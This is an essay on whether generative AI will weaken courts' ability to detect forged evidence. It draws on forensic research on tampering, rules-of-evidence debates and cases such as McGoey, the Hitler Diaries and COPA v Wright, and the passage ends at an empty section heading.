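# Will AI remove the skill barrier that has kept forged evidence detectable?

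## Forged evidence and how its genuineness is tested

Forged evidence is material made or altered to mislead a court or an investigator about its origin, date or content. It can be a paper contract, the browsing history on a laptop, a photograph or a voice recording. Courts have always dealt with forged documents and altered photographs, and *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of the International Criminal Court, calls the worry about AI-made fakes serious but "familiar in structure". Forgeries have usually been discovered because the forger did not know something, overlooked a trace or could not change a record that someone else held. Examiners have relied on a skill barrier, the knowledge and effort it takes to make a forgery that passes examination, because they have seldom had a method that catches every fake. Generative AI, software that produces text,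 images, audio and video on request, might lower that barrier or remove it.

### The McGoey trusts

In January 2019 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice decided *McGoey (Re)*, a bankruptcy case in which a typeface exposed a forgery. In June 2017 a court had ordered Gerald McGoey, former chief executive of the Canadian telecommunications company Look Communications, to repay the company about $5.6 million in compensation. He was bankrupt by that December. He and his wife Kathryn jointly owned a cottage in Muskoka, bought in 1994, and a farm in Caledon, bought in 2003. The couple argued that they held both properties in trust for their children. Canadian bankruptcy law prevents creditors from claiming property that a bankrupt person holds in trust for someone else. As proof the couple produced two documents, dated 4 January 1995 and 4 March 2004, which McGoey testified he had drawn up himself,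 without a lawyer or an accountant.

The trustee in bankruptcy, who collects a bankrupt's assets for the creditors, brought in Thomas Phinney, a typography expert who had spent a decade at the software company Adobe. *Foiled by Fonts*, by the law firm WeirFoulds, describes his findings. The 1995 document used the font Cambria. Work on Cambria began in 2002, and Microsoft first released it to the public in January 2007, with Windows Vista and Office 2007. The 2004 document used Calibri, which has much the same history. In March 2004 only a Microsoft employee, consultant or contract designer could have typed a page in Calibri. Even that person would have had trouble producing this one, because its numerals were in a style that became Calibri's default only after November 2005. The McGoeys called no expert and could not explain the discrepancy.

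Justice Michael Penny found that the documents did not exist on the dates written on them. He wrote that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports the conclusion" that the trusts were shams. All About Estates' summary of the ruling, *Sham(e) on You!*, describes Phinney's report as the centrepiece of that conclusion. The creditors got access to McGoey's share of both properties.

Newser's *Alleged Fraudster Made a Really Poor Font Choice* (2019) quotes a remark from the *National Post* that the ruse might never have been discovered had McGoey used Times New Roman, a common Microsoft default before 2007. But in *Font expert exposes phony trust documents* (Macnab, 2019), Breanna Needham, who acted for the trustee, says the font finding would not have been enough on its own. Phinney's evidence ruled out any date before 2007, but McGoey could foresee serious financial trouble only from about 2010.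 In the some three years between, the couple might have written the pages honestly, put the wrong date on them and still meant to create a trust.

Other facts closed that gap. The Bank of Montreal had lent money against the cottage, but its paperwork did not mention a trust, and nobody had registered one on the title. A land transfer tax statement from 2012 described the McGoeys as the beneficial owners of the cottage, more than 17 years after they had supposedly given up that status. A lawyer at Shibley Righton, another firm, called the font "icing on the cake" and thought the trustee would have won without it.

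That may well be right about the outcome, but the *Post*'s remark still holds for the documents themselves. The typeface was the only flaw on the page that established a date. The other evidence against the McGoeys came from their conduct and from paperwork they had given to banks and public offices. Chance also played a part in the page being examined so closely. James Renihan, another of the trustee's lawyers, told Macnab that consulting font experts is not routine. The creditors looked because earlier rulings had found McGoey less than honest and because the trusts came as a surprise. McGoey lacked a single public fact, the release date of a font, and an AI assistant can supply that kind of fact to anyone.

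### Tampering, custody and hashes

A document that carries its maker's real signature can still be forged evidence if its date is false. McGoey made new pages, whereas tampering means deliberately changing, adding or removing traces in material that already exists, such as the dates in a computer's log. Digital evidence also changes by accident. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) distinguishes tampering from contamination, as when an investigator starts up a seized computer the wrong way and alters many of its recorded times, and from the ordinary passage of time, as when a log overwrites its oldest entries.

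Anti-forensics is the broader term for deliberate acts meant to make evidence unavailable, misleading or useless to an investigation, including wiping a disk or hiding a file as well as forging one. Specialists have never agreed on exactly what it covers. In *SoK*, a review of 123 publications, Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) collected eight competing definitions. They point out that the same techniques can have legitimate uses, so intent is part of the concept. Data falsification or manipulation was the most common subject, examined in 42 of the publications.

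In court, authentication means showing that an item is what the party presenting it says it is, under rules that differ between courts. Image examiners use the word more specifically. *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, guidance from a body of forensic practitioners called the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), defines it as determining whether a picture truly and accurately represents its subjects and events. The guidance warns examiners not to confuse this with integrity, which means only that the item is complete and unaltered since an investigator acquired it.

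A chain of custody and a hash both help show that evidence has not been altered. A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes the purpose of each transfer. A hash is a short value that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change. When examiners seize a laptop, they normally make a disk image, a complete copy of its storage, and work on that. Under SWGDE's *Data Integrity Within Computer Forensics*, they compute one hash as they make the copy and another before they analyse it. If the two values match, the copy has not changed in between. The same routine works for a memory image, a copy of the machine's working memory at a given moment.

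Metadata, the information stored with a file that describes it, offers limited protection against forgery because whoever controls the file can often change it. A photograph's metadata may give the camera's make and serial number, when and where the photograph was taken, and the software that later processed it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) cautions that these entries may be missing or altered.

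A hash can reveal only changes made after someone computes it. A hash of a scan of the McGoeys' cottage document would have proved that the scan in court matched the one in the trustee's files, but not that anyone typed the page in 1995. *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) describes two gaps. A person can tamper with evidence before anyone takes the first hash, which requires only access to the device before the police arrive or a dishonest officer at the scene. A person can also change both the evidence and the written record of its hash, which requires access to the investigators' files. The researchers based their experiments on the digital equivalent of a police officer planting drugs during a search.

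Hashes and custody logs therefore cannot reveal tampering that happened before the seizure, however carefully investigators keep them. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) quotes a standard textbook by Eoghan Casey on cases in which attorneys challenged digital evidence merely because someone could in theory have altered it. Casey thinks doubt about what happened before collection usually lowers the weight a court gives the evidence but does not necessarily keep it out.

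### Traces of tampering

For anything that happened before the first hash, examiners have to look at the evidence itself. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) divides the traces they may find into two kinds.

A first-order trace is a contradiction that tampering leaves within the evidence itself. For example, a web browser keeps a history of the pages a user has visited and a cache of material downloaded from those pages. Someone who inserts a false visit into the history may leave a cache that contradicts it. The Cambria lettering on a page supposedly from 1995 was also a first-order trace.

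A second-order trace is one that tampering leaves behind. If someone uses a program to give a file a false date, the true date may be lost permanently and the new one may fit with everything around it, but the computer will usually hold some sign that the program ran. Removing that sign can leave another.

Neither kind proves intent. The 2025 study gives the example of files dated 1 January 1970. Someone may have set that date to hide the real one, but many computers count time from that date, so it also appears when software fails to fill in the field. An examiner who finds a contradiction still has to ask what ordinary event could have caused it.

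Agreement between sources, by contrast, suggests that evidence is genuine. Vanini and colleagues describe the C-Scale, which examiners use to express how strong a finding is. A conclusion ranks higher when more independent sources support it, and higher still if those sources are hard to alter. But examiners must already know which sources are hard to alter. Nobody had worked that out systematically, and Vanini and colleagues try to do so.

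### The inference from effort, motive and competence

Examiners usually find no sign of tampering and must decide how strongly that suggests the evidence is genuine. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling describe the usual reasoning, which comes from work with physical evidence. By this reasoning, tampering is improbable if there are no clear signs of it, it would have taken great effort, and nobody in a position to do it shows a motive or the competence.

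This yields a probability, and examiners can rarely get more. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, note that inductive reasoning, which moves from observations to a probable conclusion, is the most common kind in digital forensics. The alternative is to build a formal model of the computer and deduce what must have happened on it, but for real machines the number of possible histories grows too large to search. An earlier review by Neale counted 27 published techniques for recognising tampering, none of which had a public implementation that a practitioner could use.

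Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the structure of the inference easier to see:

odds of tampering, given no signs = odds of tampering before the examination × (chance that a forgery shows no signs ÷ chance that a genuine item shows no signs)

Motive, effort and competence all affect how often people forge evidence, since people seldom attempt what they have no reason to do or cannot do. Competence also affects how often a forgery shows no signs, because a skilled forger leaves fewer. A rise in competence therefore makes it more likely, in two ways, that an item with no signs of forgery is forged. Suppose, using invented figures, that one item in 100 is forged, that nine forgeries in ten show signs of it, and that genuine items never do. About one in 1,000 items with no signs is then a forgery. If five items in 100 are forged and half of the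 forgeries show no signs, the figure rises to about one in 40. Either change alone would raise the risk about fivefold, and together they raise it about 25-fold.

Motive is often little help in showing that a document is genuine, because parties to a lawsuit usually stand to gain from a helpful document. Justice Penny found that McGoey had a motive from early 2010. When a party has a motive, the inference that a document is genuine depends on the effort and skill needed to forge it. SWGDE's guidance for examiners includes asking whether another party had access to a suspect image and the skill, time, hardware and software to manipulate it. SWGDE acknowledges that a person can already alter a single still picture in ways that current tools may miss, and that this is getting easier. It recommends examining a series of images of the same subject wherever possible.

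AI directly affects those two premises. An examiner could once learn something from a suspect's lack of training in image editing or computing. That lack is weaker evidence if the suspect can describe the wanted result in plain words to an AI tool that can produce it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, dates the shift to 2024 and 2025, when image generators that take instructions in ordinary language made sophisticated document manipulation available to more attackers.

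As early as 2003, the engineer Michael Caloyannides wrote that a sophisticated enough manipulator can alter digital data undetectably, however competent and well equipped the experts are. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling quote him, but in their own experiments examiners caught most of the forgeries. However, the forgers in those experiments were computer science students working by hand.

How much the competence premise has weakened depends on the checks a forgery must pass. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available image generators and found that they imitated the look of identity documents but not the structural and forensic features that a specialist checks. That result is compatible with the survey's, because a convincing picture of a passport can be easy to make while a passport that passes forensic examination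 is still hard to produce, at least with the models available at the start of 2026. A typed declaration of trust is much easier to forge than a passport because it has no hologram, security printing or issuing office. The main obstacle to forging McGoey's page was knowing which fonts existed in 1995.

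## Three answers to whether AI removes the barrier

Gerald McGoey's forged trusts can support three different predictions about AI. McGoey did not know when Microsoft released a font, and an AI assistant could have told him. A bank and a public office also held paperwork inconsistent with his account, which an assistant could not have changed. The judge who exposed the forgery applied ordinary rules of evidence and needed no new law.

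Writers on forged evidence tend to give one of three answers, though several hold parts of more than one. Some lawyers, former judges and forensic experts expect the barrier to fall, because AI cheaply supplies the skill that forgers used to lack. A group of digital forensics researchers argues that skill was never the main obstacle, because computers and other people keep records that a forger cannot easily make consistent with a forgery. Many rule-makers and legal scholars think courts can handle forgeries under existing rules, and worry more that judges and juries will stop believing genuine evidence.

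### The barrier falls

The argument is older than generative AI. Caloyannides warned of undetectable alteration in *Digital "evidence" and reasonable doubt* (2003). In *Digital "Evidence" is Often Evidence of Nothing* (2006), he wrote that judges and juries wrongly take digital data to be "inherently unalterable", when people can change it very easily and detecting the change "can be impossible". He added that data can get onto a computer without the owner's knowledge, so an incriminating file does not prove that the owner put it there.

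Caloyannides was writing about what is possible. A judge could accept that a brilliant manipulator might fool every expert and still trust nearly every exhibit, because few litigants have that skill or can hire someone who does. Generative AI strengthens Caloyannides's argument if it makes such skill common.

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that someone has made or altered with AI to look or sound genuine. Around 2020, in ABA Journal's *Courts and lawyers struggle with growing prevalence of deepfakes*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, conceded that he would probably never stop state-sponsored actors, Hollywood studios or highly talented forgers from making them. But he promised to "absolutely take it out of the hands of" people who download some code and run it on a laptop. In July 2025 he told Axios, for *Courts aren't ready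 for AI-generated evidence*, that AI tools had already perfected fake images and audio and would do the same for video in less than two years. By June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), the rise of deepfakes had left him doubting his own skill. His doubt doesn't measure how often experts misjudge evidence, and he co-founded GetReal Security, a company whose business is countering deepfakes. Still, it is a change from his earlier confidence that he could stop amateurs.

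Other examiners describe methods that soon stop working. Joseph Pochron, who runs digital investigations at the firm Nardello & Co., complained that commercial AI detectors give a percentage without showing how they reached it, which leaves room for misreading. His team had begun transcribing suspect recordings to see whether the sentences followed patterns common in AI writing. According to Axios, that method too would be useless within a year.

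Lawyers have reached similar conclusions. Maura Grossman, a scholar of evidence and technology, and Paul Grimm, a retired judge, write in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025) that telling authentic from fake content has become "nearly impossible", even for computer scientists. In a submission to the committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence, Delfino (2025), a law professor, warned that the usual ways of authenticating an exhibit, such as witness testimony and metadata checks, may fail to detect AI manipulation. She listed fake confessions and altered historical records among the possible results.

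AI companies joined these warnings in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026), OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to recognise deepfake evidence, and Meta also warned of the challenge to US courts. Both companies build generative models, so they know better than most outsiders what such models can produce. But they do not have comparable expertise in tracing a file's history, and most of these warnings concern how an item looks or sounds.

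That limit matters less if nobody traces the history. Most exhibits never reach a forensic examiner, and the trustee's lawyers in the McGoey case said that even they did not routinely hire font experts. ABA Journal (2026) reported on a legal technology conference where one speaker, Embry, imagined a husband bringing an audiotape of threats to a domestic assault hearing. Embry said the judge's reaction would be "that it's probably valid". Another speaker, Rodriguez, expected the same trouble in employment disputes, where a fake recording of a racist remark could justify a dismissal or support a claim against a manager.

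The legal test for admitting an exhibit is also easy to pass. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party presenting an item needs only enough evidence that a jury could find it genuine, and the judge does not decide whether it is. A witness who recognises the voice on a recording may be enough. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) explains that Canadian federal law presumes an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard. A court first asks, "is it technically a photograph?", and considers how far to trust it only after admitting it.

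Together, these points make a stronger argument than Caloyannides had. An AI-made recording does not have to fool the best examiner in the country if the only people assessing it are a busy judge and an opponent who cannot afford an expert. In those cases, the skill barrier was mainly the difficulty of imitating a particular person's voice or face, which is the part of forgery that generative AI does best.

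A British custody case from 2019 shows how the older barrier worked. A mother used widely available software and online tutorials to doctor a recording so that her husband seemed to threaten her. His lawyer, Byron James, told a newspaper that his experts had exposed the change by studying the recording's metadata. She had learned to edit sound but didn't know enough about the metadata, and her husband could pay people who did. People who expect AI to remove the barrier think that mistakes like hers will become rarer while experts remain as expensive as before.

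### Skill was never the main barrier

The researchers who have studied tampering most closely are Felix Freiling, Janine Schneider, Céline Vanini and their co-authors, at universities in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. They concede that a person can change almost any single entry on a computer, but doubt that a person can change everything that refers to the same event. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* contrasts this view with that of Caloyannides, who thought digital evidence was easier to tamper with than physical evidence. Schneider and her colleagues found it at least as hard to tamper with in the special cases they tested.

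Their argument has three parts, the first of which is repetition. In normal operation, a computer records one event in many places, and few users know all of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten places on a laptop record a download, and that a forger has an independent 90 per cent chance of dealing correctly with each. The forger then gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time. With 20 places, the figure is about 12 per cent. A forger who is good at each step is therefore still likely to leave a contradiction somewhere, the first-order trace that examiners look for.

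AI might improve these odds by giving forgers better advice. If the chance of success at each place rises to 99 per cent, the forger succeeds overall about 90 per cent of the time with ten places and 82 per cent with 20. Having many places to get right increases the effect of small gaps in a forger's knowledge, so it protects the evidence only as long as those gaps remain.

The second part is that tampering is itself an event, which can leave its own traces. The 2025 study distinguishes dead tampering, in which the forger controls every bit of a copied disk, from live tampering on a running machine. Earlier experiments used dead tampering because it is the worst case for an examiner. Vanini and her colleagues consider live tampering more realistic, since most people who want to change a record are in a hurry, working remotely, or unable to edit a disk at such a low level. On a running machine,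 the forger also has to deal with second-order traces, which are left by the tampering itself. If the forger asked a hosted AI assistant for help, its operator may also have a log of the conversation.

The ten students in the study worked as if they had a fixed amount of time and effort, which the researchers call a tampering budget, and spent it on the records that were easiest to change. This suggests that an examiner should give most weight to the records that a person with a limited budget would leave alone. But ten students from one course, working on one scenario, cannot establish how a determined adversary behaves, as the researchers acknowledge.

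Finally, other people hold copies. An email exists on the sender's device, with the companies that carried it, and with the recipient, so someone who rewrites his own copy leaves the others unchanged. Examiners use the term "independent record" for a record of the same event held by someone the forger does not control. Greater knowledge does not help the forger alter such a record. In the laptop example, one record on somebody else's server reduces the forger's chance of complete success to zero, even if he deals perfectly with every place on the laptop, provided that someone obtains that record and compares it.

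This is the strongest part of the argument, and people alarmed about AI rely on it too. Pochron told Axios that when a client gives him a forwarded email, he asks, "where's the original?" The original may carry metadata or other material that settles whether the email is genuine. He and other experts urge people to keep the original voicemails, messages and photographs.

"Skill was never the main barrier" is nonetheless a stronger claim than these researchers make in print. They say the success of tampering depends on what the person knows about the traces a computer keeps and on the technical restrictions on changing them. AI can plausibly supply the knowledge, but it does not give the person access to a bank's archive or a telephone company's logs, and it may not help much with records that the operating system protects from its own user.

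Their evidence also comes from whole computers, while many exhibits arrive as a single file. A court has no other data to check a generated voice recording against unless it insists on seeing the device that supposedly made it. A forger who starts from nothing avoids many of the contradictions that come from altering an existing machine, but cannot produce the history that a real recording would usually have. The missing history can expose the forger only if someone asks for it.

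### Courts have always dealt with forgery

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is a panel of judges, lawyers and scholars that proposes changes to the US federal rules of evidence. It concluded in a report that federal courts had dealt adequately with forged evidence for years under the existing rules, a history that "cautions against a special rule on deepfakes". The committee compared deepfakes with hacking, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. When a litigant alleges that someone hacked a social media account, courts already require some proof before they take the allegation seriously. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, also treated keeping the existing rules as a serious option, and his survey of the proposals includes one headed "No Change Is Necessary" (Capra, 2024).

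Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford Law School, told the ABA Journal around 2020 that courts had proved "robust against generations and generations of fakes", from forgeries and doctored photocopies to Photoshopped images. The same article quotes Michael Berger, a Colorado appeal judge who ruled on whether a jury should have heard a voicemail in a murder case. Berger accepted that almost any computer owner with the right software could falsify a recording, but he did not think this justified strict rules for every case, including those where nobody had made a plausible claim of alteration.

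The available counts also support patience. A witness's testimony, published by U.S. Courts (2026) for a January hearing, cited the reporter's November 2025 memorandum, which had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, then surveyed 931 judges for the committee. IBTimes UK reported that only 15 of them (1.6%) had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

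These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The survey counted only challenges, so we can't tell from it how many exhibits were fake or how many fakes went unchallenged. It covered federal judges, but state courts hear most American divorce, custody and domestic violence cases. Reported cases also leave out many trial rulings. In 2025 a California trial court dismissed a suit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that AI had probably produced or altered the plaintiffs' evidence. The judge noticed that the people in the videos barely moved their faces. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that the small number of cases should not give "false comfort", since "a successful deepfake is one that's not going to be detected".

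Her objection is sound, but it shows only that court reports would look much the same whether there were few successful deepfakes or many. Defenders of the existing rules still need a further argument, and they point to the opposite error, in which courts reject genuine evidence as fake.

Two law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. Pfefferkorn feared that jurors would arrive in court "less ready to believe what they see". Farid, despite his fears about fakes, told Axios that a false claim of tampering with police body-camera footage "could gain some traction" in places where people distrust the police. Grossman, who thinks fakes nearly impossible to recognise, warned in remarks published by Thomson Reuters that too much caution would lead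 jurors to "question all evidence, even legitimate evidence". She also wanted courts to give jurors guidance so that they would not start examining exhibits with their own methods.

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises similar, non-binding guidance from the body that oversees Canada's senior judges. The Council warns that people may pass off fakes as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and it recommends familiar tools such as chain of custody and cross-examination for both risks. It advises judges to decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it because the technology exists or brush it aside. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police footage. According to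 Hazlett, most Canadian deepfake cases so far have been of this kind.

Existing rules can also be strict. According to FindLaw, New York's highest court considered video clips in *Matter of M.S.* whose original camera feed was unavailable and whose chain of custody had a large unexplained gap. The judges held that nobody had adequately shown where the clips came from, and that matching details could not make up for this because a fabricated video can easily include accurate details about real people and places. They applied the ordinary law of authentication and relied on the file's history, as the forensic researchers would.

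But this answer depends on educating judges. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that judges can manage alleged AI-made evidence under the current rules if they have been adequately educated about it. It also describes the present threshold for admission as low. The rules committee has also hedged. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, it decided in 2025 not to put a draft rule on deepfakes out for public comment, but it had a provision ready for rapid use if problems arose. Capra, in remarks reported by PYMNTS, called this having "something in the bullpen". Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reports that the committee delayed action again at its May 2026 meeting while it studied the survey and organised a symposium.

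### Where the answers part

AI removes the barrier only if it supplies most of what forgers who were caught lacked. Facts are the easiest part to supply, but McGoey could probably have found Cambria's release date with a web search. He seems never to have realised that the font mattered. An assistant would help such a person only if it raised the problem unprompted or produced the whole document without the flaw. The forensic researchers add that some forgers lacked access, which advice can't provide. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving unskilled people AI tools and having examiners inspect what they make.

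Loans, land deals and company payments leave records with many people and institutions, so a forger in a commercial dispute usually has to contradict someone else's records. A private quarrel may leave only one recording on one phone. If most forged evidence concerns commercial dealings, the forensic researchers are right to be fairly calm, at least where a party can get hold of the records. Their best argument applies to few cases if most of it concerns threats, insults and promises made in private.

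**The cost of examination.** Even a method that works may cost more than a case is worth. The creditors in the McGoey case were pursuing millions of dollars and could pay for a typography expert, but a parent in a custody hearing may not be able to afford any expert. Henry Ajder, who studied deepfakes for the detection company Deeptrace, told the ABA Journal around 2020 that the number of qualified experts was not growing with the technology. He concluded that courts would need automatic detectors. Deeptrace sold such detectors, and Pochron now finds automatic detectors opaque. John Simek, of the forensics firm Sensei Enterprises, expected parties with genuine recordings to pay for experts too, because jurors would ask why no expert had confirmed the recordings.

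Mitchell, writing in a Berkeley law journal, warns that parties may present fakes as real and may also attack real evidence as fake. A more suspicious court accepts fewer fakes but rejects more real evidence, and the balance depends on how common forgery is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that extra suspicion exposes half of all forgeries but leads courts to reject two in every 100 genuine exhibits. If ten exhibits in 1,000 are forged, courts catch five forgeries and wrongly reject about 20 genuine exhibits. If 100 in 1,000 are forged, they catch 50 and wrongly reject 18. Defenders of the present rules assume something like the first situation, while those who expect the barrier to fall think courts are moving towards the second.

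The harm from each error also depends on the case. If a criminal court accepts a forged recording, it may imprison an innocent person. If it disbelieves genuine footage, it may free a guilty one, which criminal law has traditionally treated as the lesser harm. Family courts have no such tradition to rely on, because either error can leave a child with a dangerous parent.

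## The mistakes that exposed past forgers

McGoey's typeface and his bank's paperwork illustrate two of the roughly five kinds of mistake that recur in failed forgeries. Each kind suggests that the forger lacked knowledge, care or access.

- An anachronism is something in an item that did not exist at the item's supposed date, like the Cambria lettering in McGoey's 1995 document. The forger usually lacked knowledge.
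- A contradiction between parts of the evidence appears when a forger changes one thing and leaves another that disagrees with it. This is often a failure of care. On a computer it can also be ignorance of the other places that record the same event.
- Traces of the tool are marks that the forger's software, materials or sources leave in the result. Some forgers do not know that these marks exist, and others do not look for them.
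- A conflict with an independent record exposes a forger who lacked access. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory altered its data, for example, when investigators already held an earlier copy.
- The forger's own conduct includes changing stories, missing devices and refusals to hand things over. Much of it is careless, but some of it follows from a lack of access, since nobody can produce an original that never existed.

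### The Hitler Diaries

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Hitler's diaries, sixty handwritten volumes for which it had paid 9.3 million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them. Josef Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi party records at the German Federal Archives, describes the exposure from the inside in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*.

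In May 1982 police examiners compared loose sheets from *Stern* with genuine Hitler autographs and concluded that the writing seemed to be his. *Stern* later told Henke that an American and a Swiss expert agreed, but the samples of Hitler's handwriting that the magazine supplied for comparison included other forgeries by Kujau. Some historians also thought the amount of work involved made forgery unlikely. Hugh Trevor-Roper, who vouched for the diaries before changing his mind, later said he had asked himself why anyone would forge sixty volumes when six would do. Kujau said he had finished one volume in three hours.

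The paper and contents of the Hitler diaries did not pass examination. In March 1983 a federal police scientist told Henke that at least one sheet might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. The reference article *Hitler Diaries* dates the additive to 1954. Later tests showed that the paper, binding and ink differed in age and that none came from the 1930s or early 1940s. Henke and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, meanwhile checked the entries against the archives, working separately so that neither would influence the other. An entry for June 1934 gave the justice minister a title not officially used before October. Another described a law that the government never issued. In an entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler urged President Hindenburg not to spare the man condemned for burning the Reichstag, but the records of the Reich Chancellery showed that Hindenburg had already refused mercy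 on 6 January.

Kujau's sources also left traces in the diaries. He copied heavily from the Nazi party newspaper and from a postwar collection of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, reproducing their errors and adding his own by misreading them. Domarus correctly recorded a telegram in which Hitler congratulated General von Epp on fifty years since joining the army. In the diary, the general congratulates Hitler on that anniversary, though Hitler was only 48. The diaries also never mentioned a secret that the newspapers had not printed, which was just as revealing.

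Henke admitted that exposing the diaries was "not very difficult" and thought any historian of recent Germany could have done it. *Stern* had kept its own historians out of the project and for a year had shown outsiders only loose sheets. Once Henke had three whole volumes, the archives took eleven days to announce that they were forgeries. Kujau had mastered the manual skill and failed mostly on facts, many of which were already in print. Of the cases here, his best supports the expectation that AI will make forgery easier. Even so, Henke needed the Chancellery's files to prove the error about Hindenburg.

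### COPA v Wright

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claims to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and sued Bitcoin's developers on that basis. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance, a group of technology and cryptocurrency companies, asked an English court to declare that he was not Satoshi. In the High Court of Justice's *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright* (2024), Mr Justice Mellor found that Wright had lied to the court "extensively and repeatedly", mostly about documents he had forged.

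Wright initially relied chiefly on 107 documents. Patrick Madden, COPA's forensic document examiner, wrote six reports for the trial. The first, served on 1 September 2023, was about 970 pages long with its appendices. COPA then asked to allege many more forgeries. Wright's lawyers put the number at around 400, or at least 180 on a narrower count (judgment, *The October application to plead further forgeries*).

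On 8 December Madden and Simon Placks, the expert whom Wright's side had instructed, issued a joint statement on 47 of the documents. According to the judge's summary, they agreed that 32 had manipulated metadata or were unreliable for other reasons, and still disagreed about the other 15. They also agreed that two sets of accounting records, which supposedly showed entries from 2009 to 2011, dated from 2020 and 2023. Wright had given Placks the 2023 set in response to problems with the first. Wright did not call Placks as a witness.

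One document was a page of handwritten minutes supposedly from 2007. The notepad's manufacturer supplied the printer's proof, which dated from 2009, and evidence that it first shipped the pad in 2012. Madden and Placks saw no reason to doubt the proof and agreed that, unless an earlier one existed, someone had manipulated the minutes. Only an independent record could reveal this anachronism. Wright evidently did not know the pad's history, and he had no control over the manufacturer's files.

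Another was a journal article about Tominaga Nakamoto, an eighteenth-century Japanese thinker, in a copy that appeared to date from 2008. The digits in its date were misaligned. Madden found an otherwise identical copy online, dated 2015, with the digits aligned. He then checked more than 180 articles from the same archive, JSTOR, to learn which footers it used in which years, and found that the footer on Wright's copy did not belong to 2008. Placks agreed that the copy was unreliable but did not call it manipulated, apparently because he thought JSTOR should confirm the footer's history.

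The experts could also compare parts of a single file. One Word document carried dates in November 2002, but its internal tally of editing time came to more than 8,000 years if read as a positive number, or about minus 13 years and seven months if read as a negative one. A time stamp from Grammarly, a program that checks writing, showed that some of the work was done in June 2016, about 13 years and seven months after the supposed date. Both experts agreed that someone had manipulated the date. COPA could not add this file to its formal allegations because of an earlier order by Mellor, but the lawyers for the Bitcoin developers used it in closing to answer Wright's claim that unusual computer settings explained such oddities.

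Two weeks after Madden's first report, Wright said he had found an old hard drive at home. It contained a disk image that he presented as a time capsule from October 2007, and 71 of his new documents came from that image. His side resisted giving Madden access to the drive. When Madden examined it, he recovered a deleted image with earlier versions of some documents. Those versions included material that did not fit 2007, which somebody had since edited out.

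Wright blamed a hacker, an explanation the High Court of Justice called "literally incredible". The hacker would have had to search a drive holding a huge number of files and, within days, pick out every document that Wright would later choose to rely on. At least two of the planted files must also have been ready on 12 September, three days before Wright said he found the drive.

His side also presented files written in LaTeX, a typesetting system, as the source of Bitcoin's founding paper. Experts for both sides agreed that the real author had used a different program, OpenOffice, and that Wright's file came close to reproducing the published paper only with the help of software not available in 2008 or 2009.

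Wright's conduct was also evidence against him. He offered his technical explanations only after the experts had exposed the forgeries. In September 2023 his side dismissed a question about the operating systems used for his documents as irrelevant, but by the trial operating systems were central to his defence. COPA counted 102 times that he invoked them in the witness box. He also forged an email during the trial, dated 18 February 2024, about the disputed accounting records and his former solicitors, Ontier. Madden addressed it in his sixth report, served ten days later.

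Mellor judged most of the forgeries "clumsy", although Wright had a background in IT security and said that he had written a textbook on digital forensics and taught the subject at a police college. Mellor recalled Wright saying at least twice that he would have done a much better job if he had wanted to forge a document. Wright was trying to fabricate several years of records across a great many files, and each file gave him another chance to contradict himself. He also could not give the simplest proof that he was Satoshi, which was to move some of the earliest bitcoins. Mellor observed that the real Satoshi could have done this, but it requires secret keys that Wright could not produce.

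The case is weaker evidence about a forger who needs only one document. Mellor said that he had not judged a file forged merely because it contained fonts, software versions or time stamps later than its supposed date. If there had been just one or two suspect documents with only those flaws, he wrote, the case "might look very different". Once his findings reached "a critical mass", each supported the others. The experts had also failed at first to agree on 15 of the 47 documents, and few litigants could pay for analysis on the scale of Madden's.

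### The Rossbach text messages

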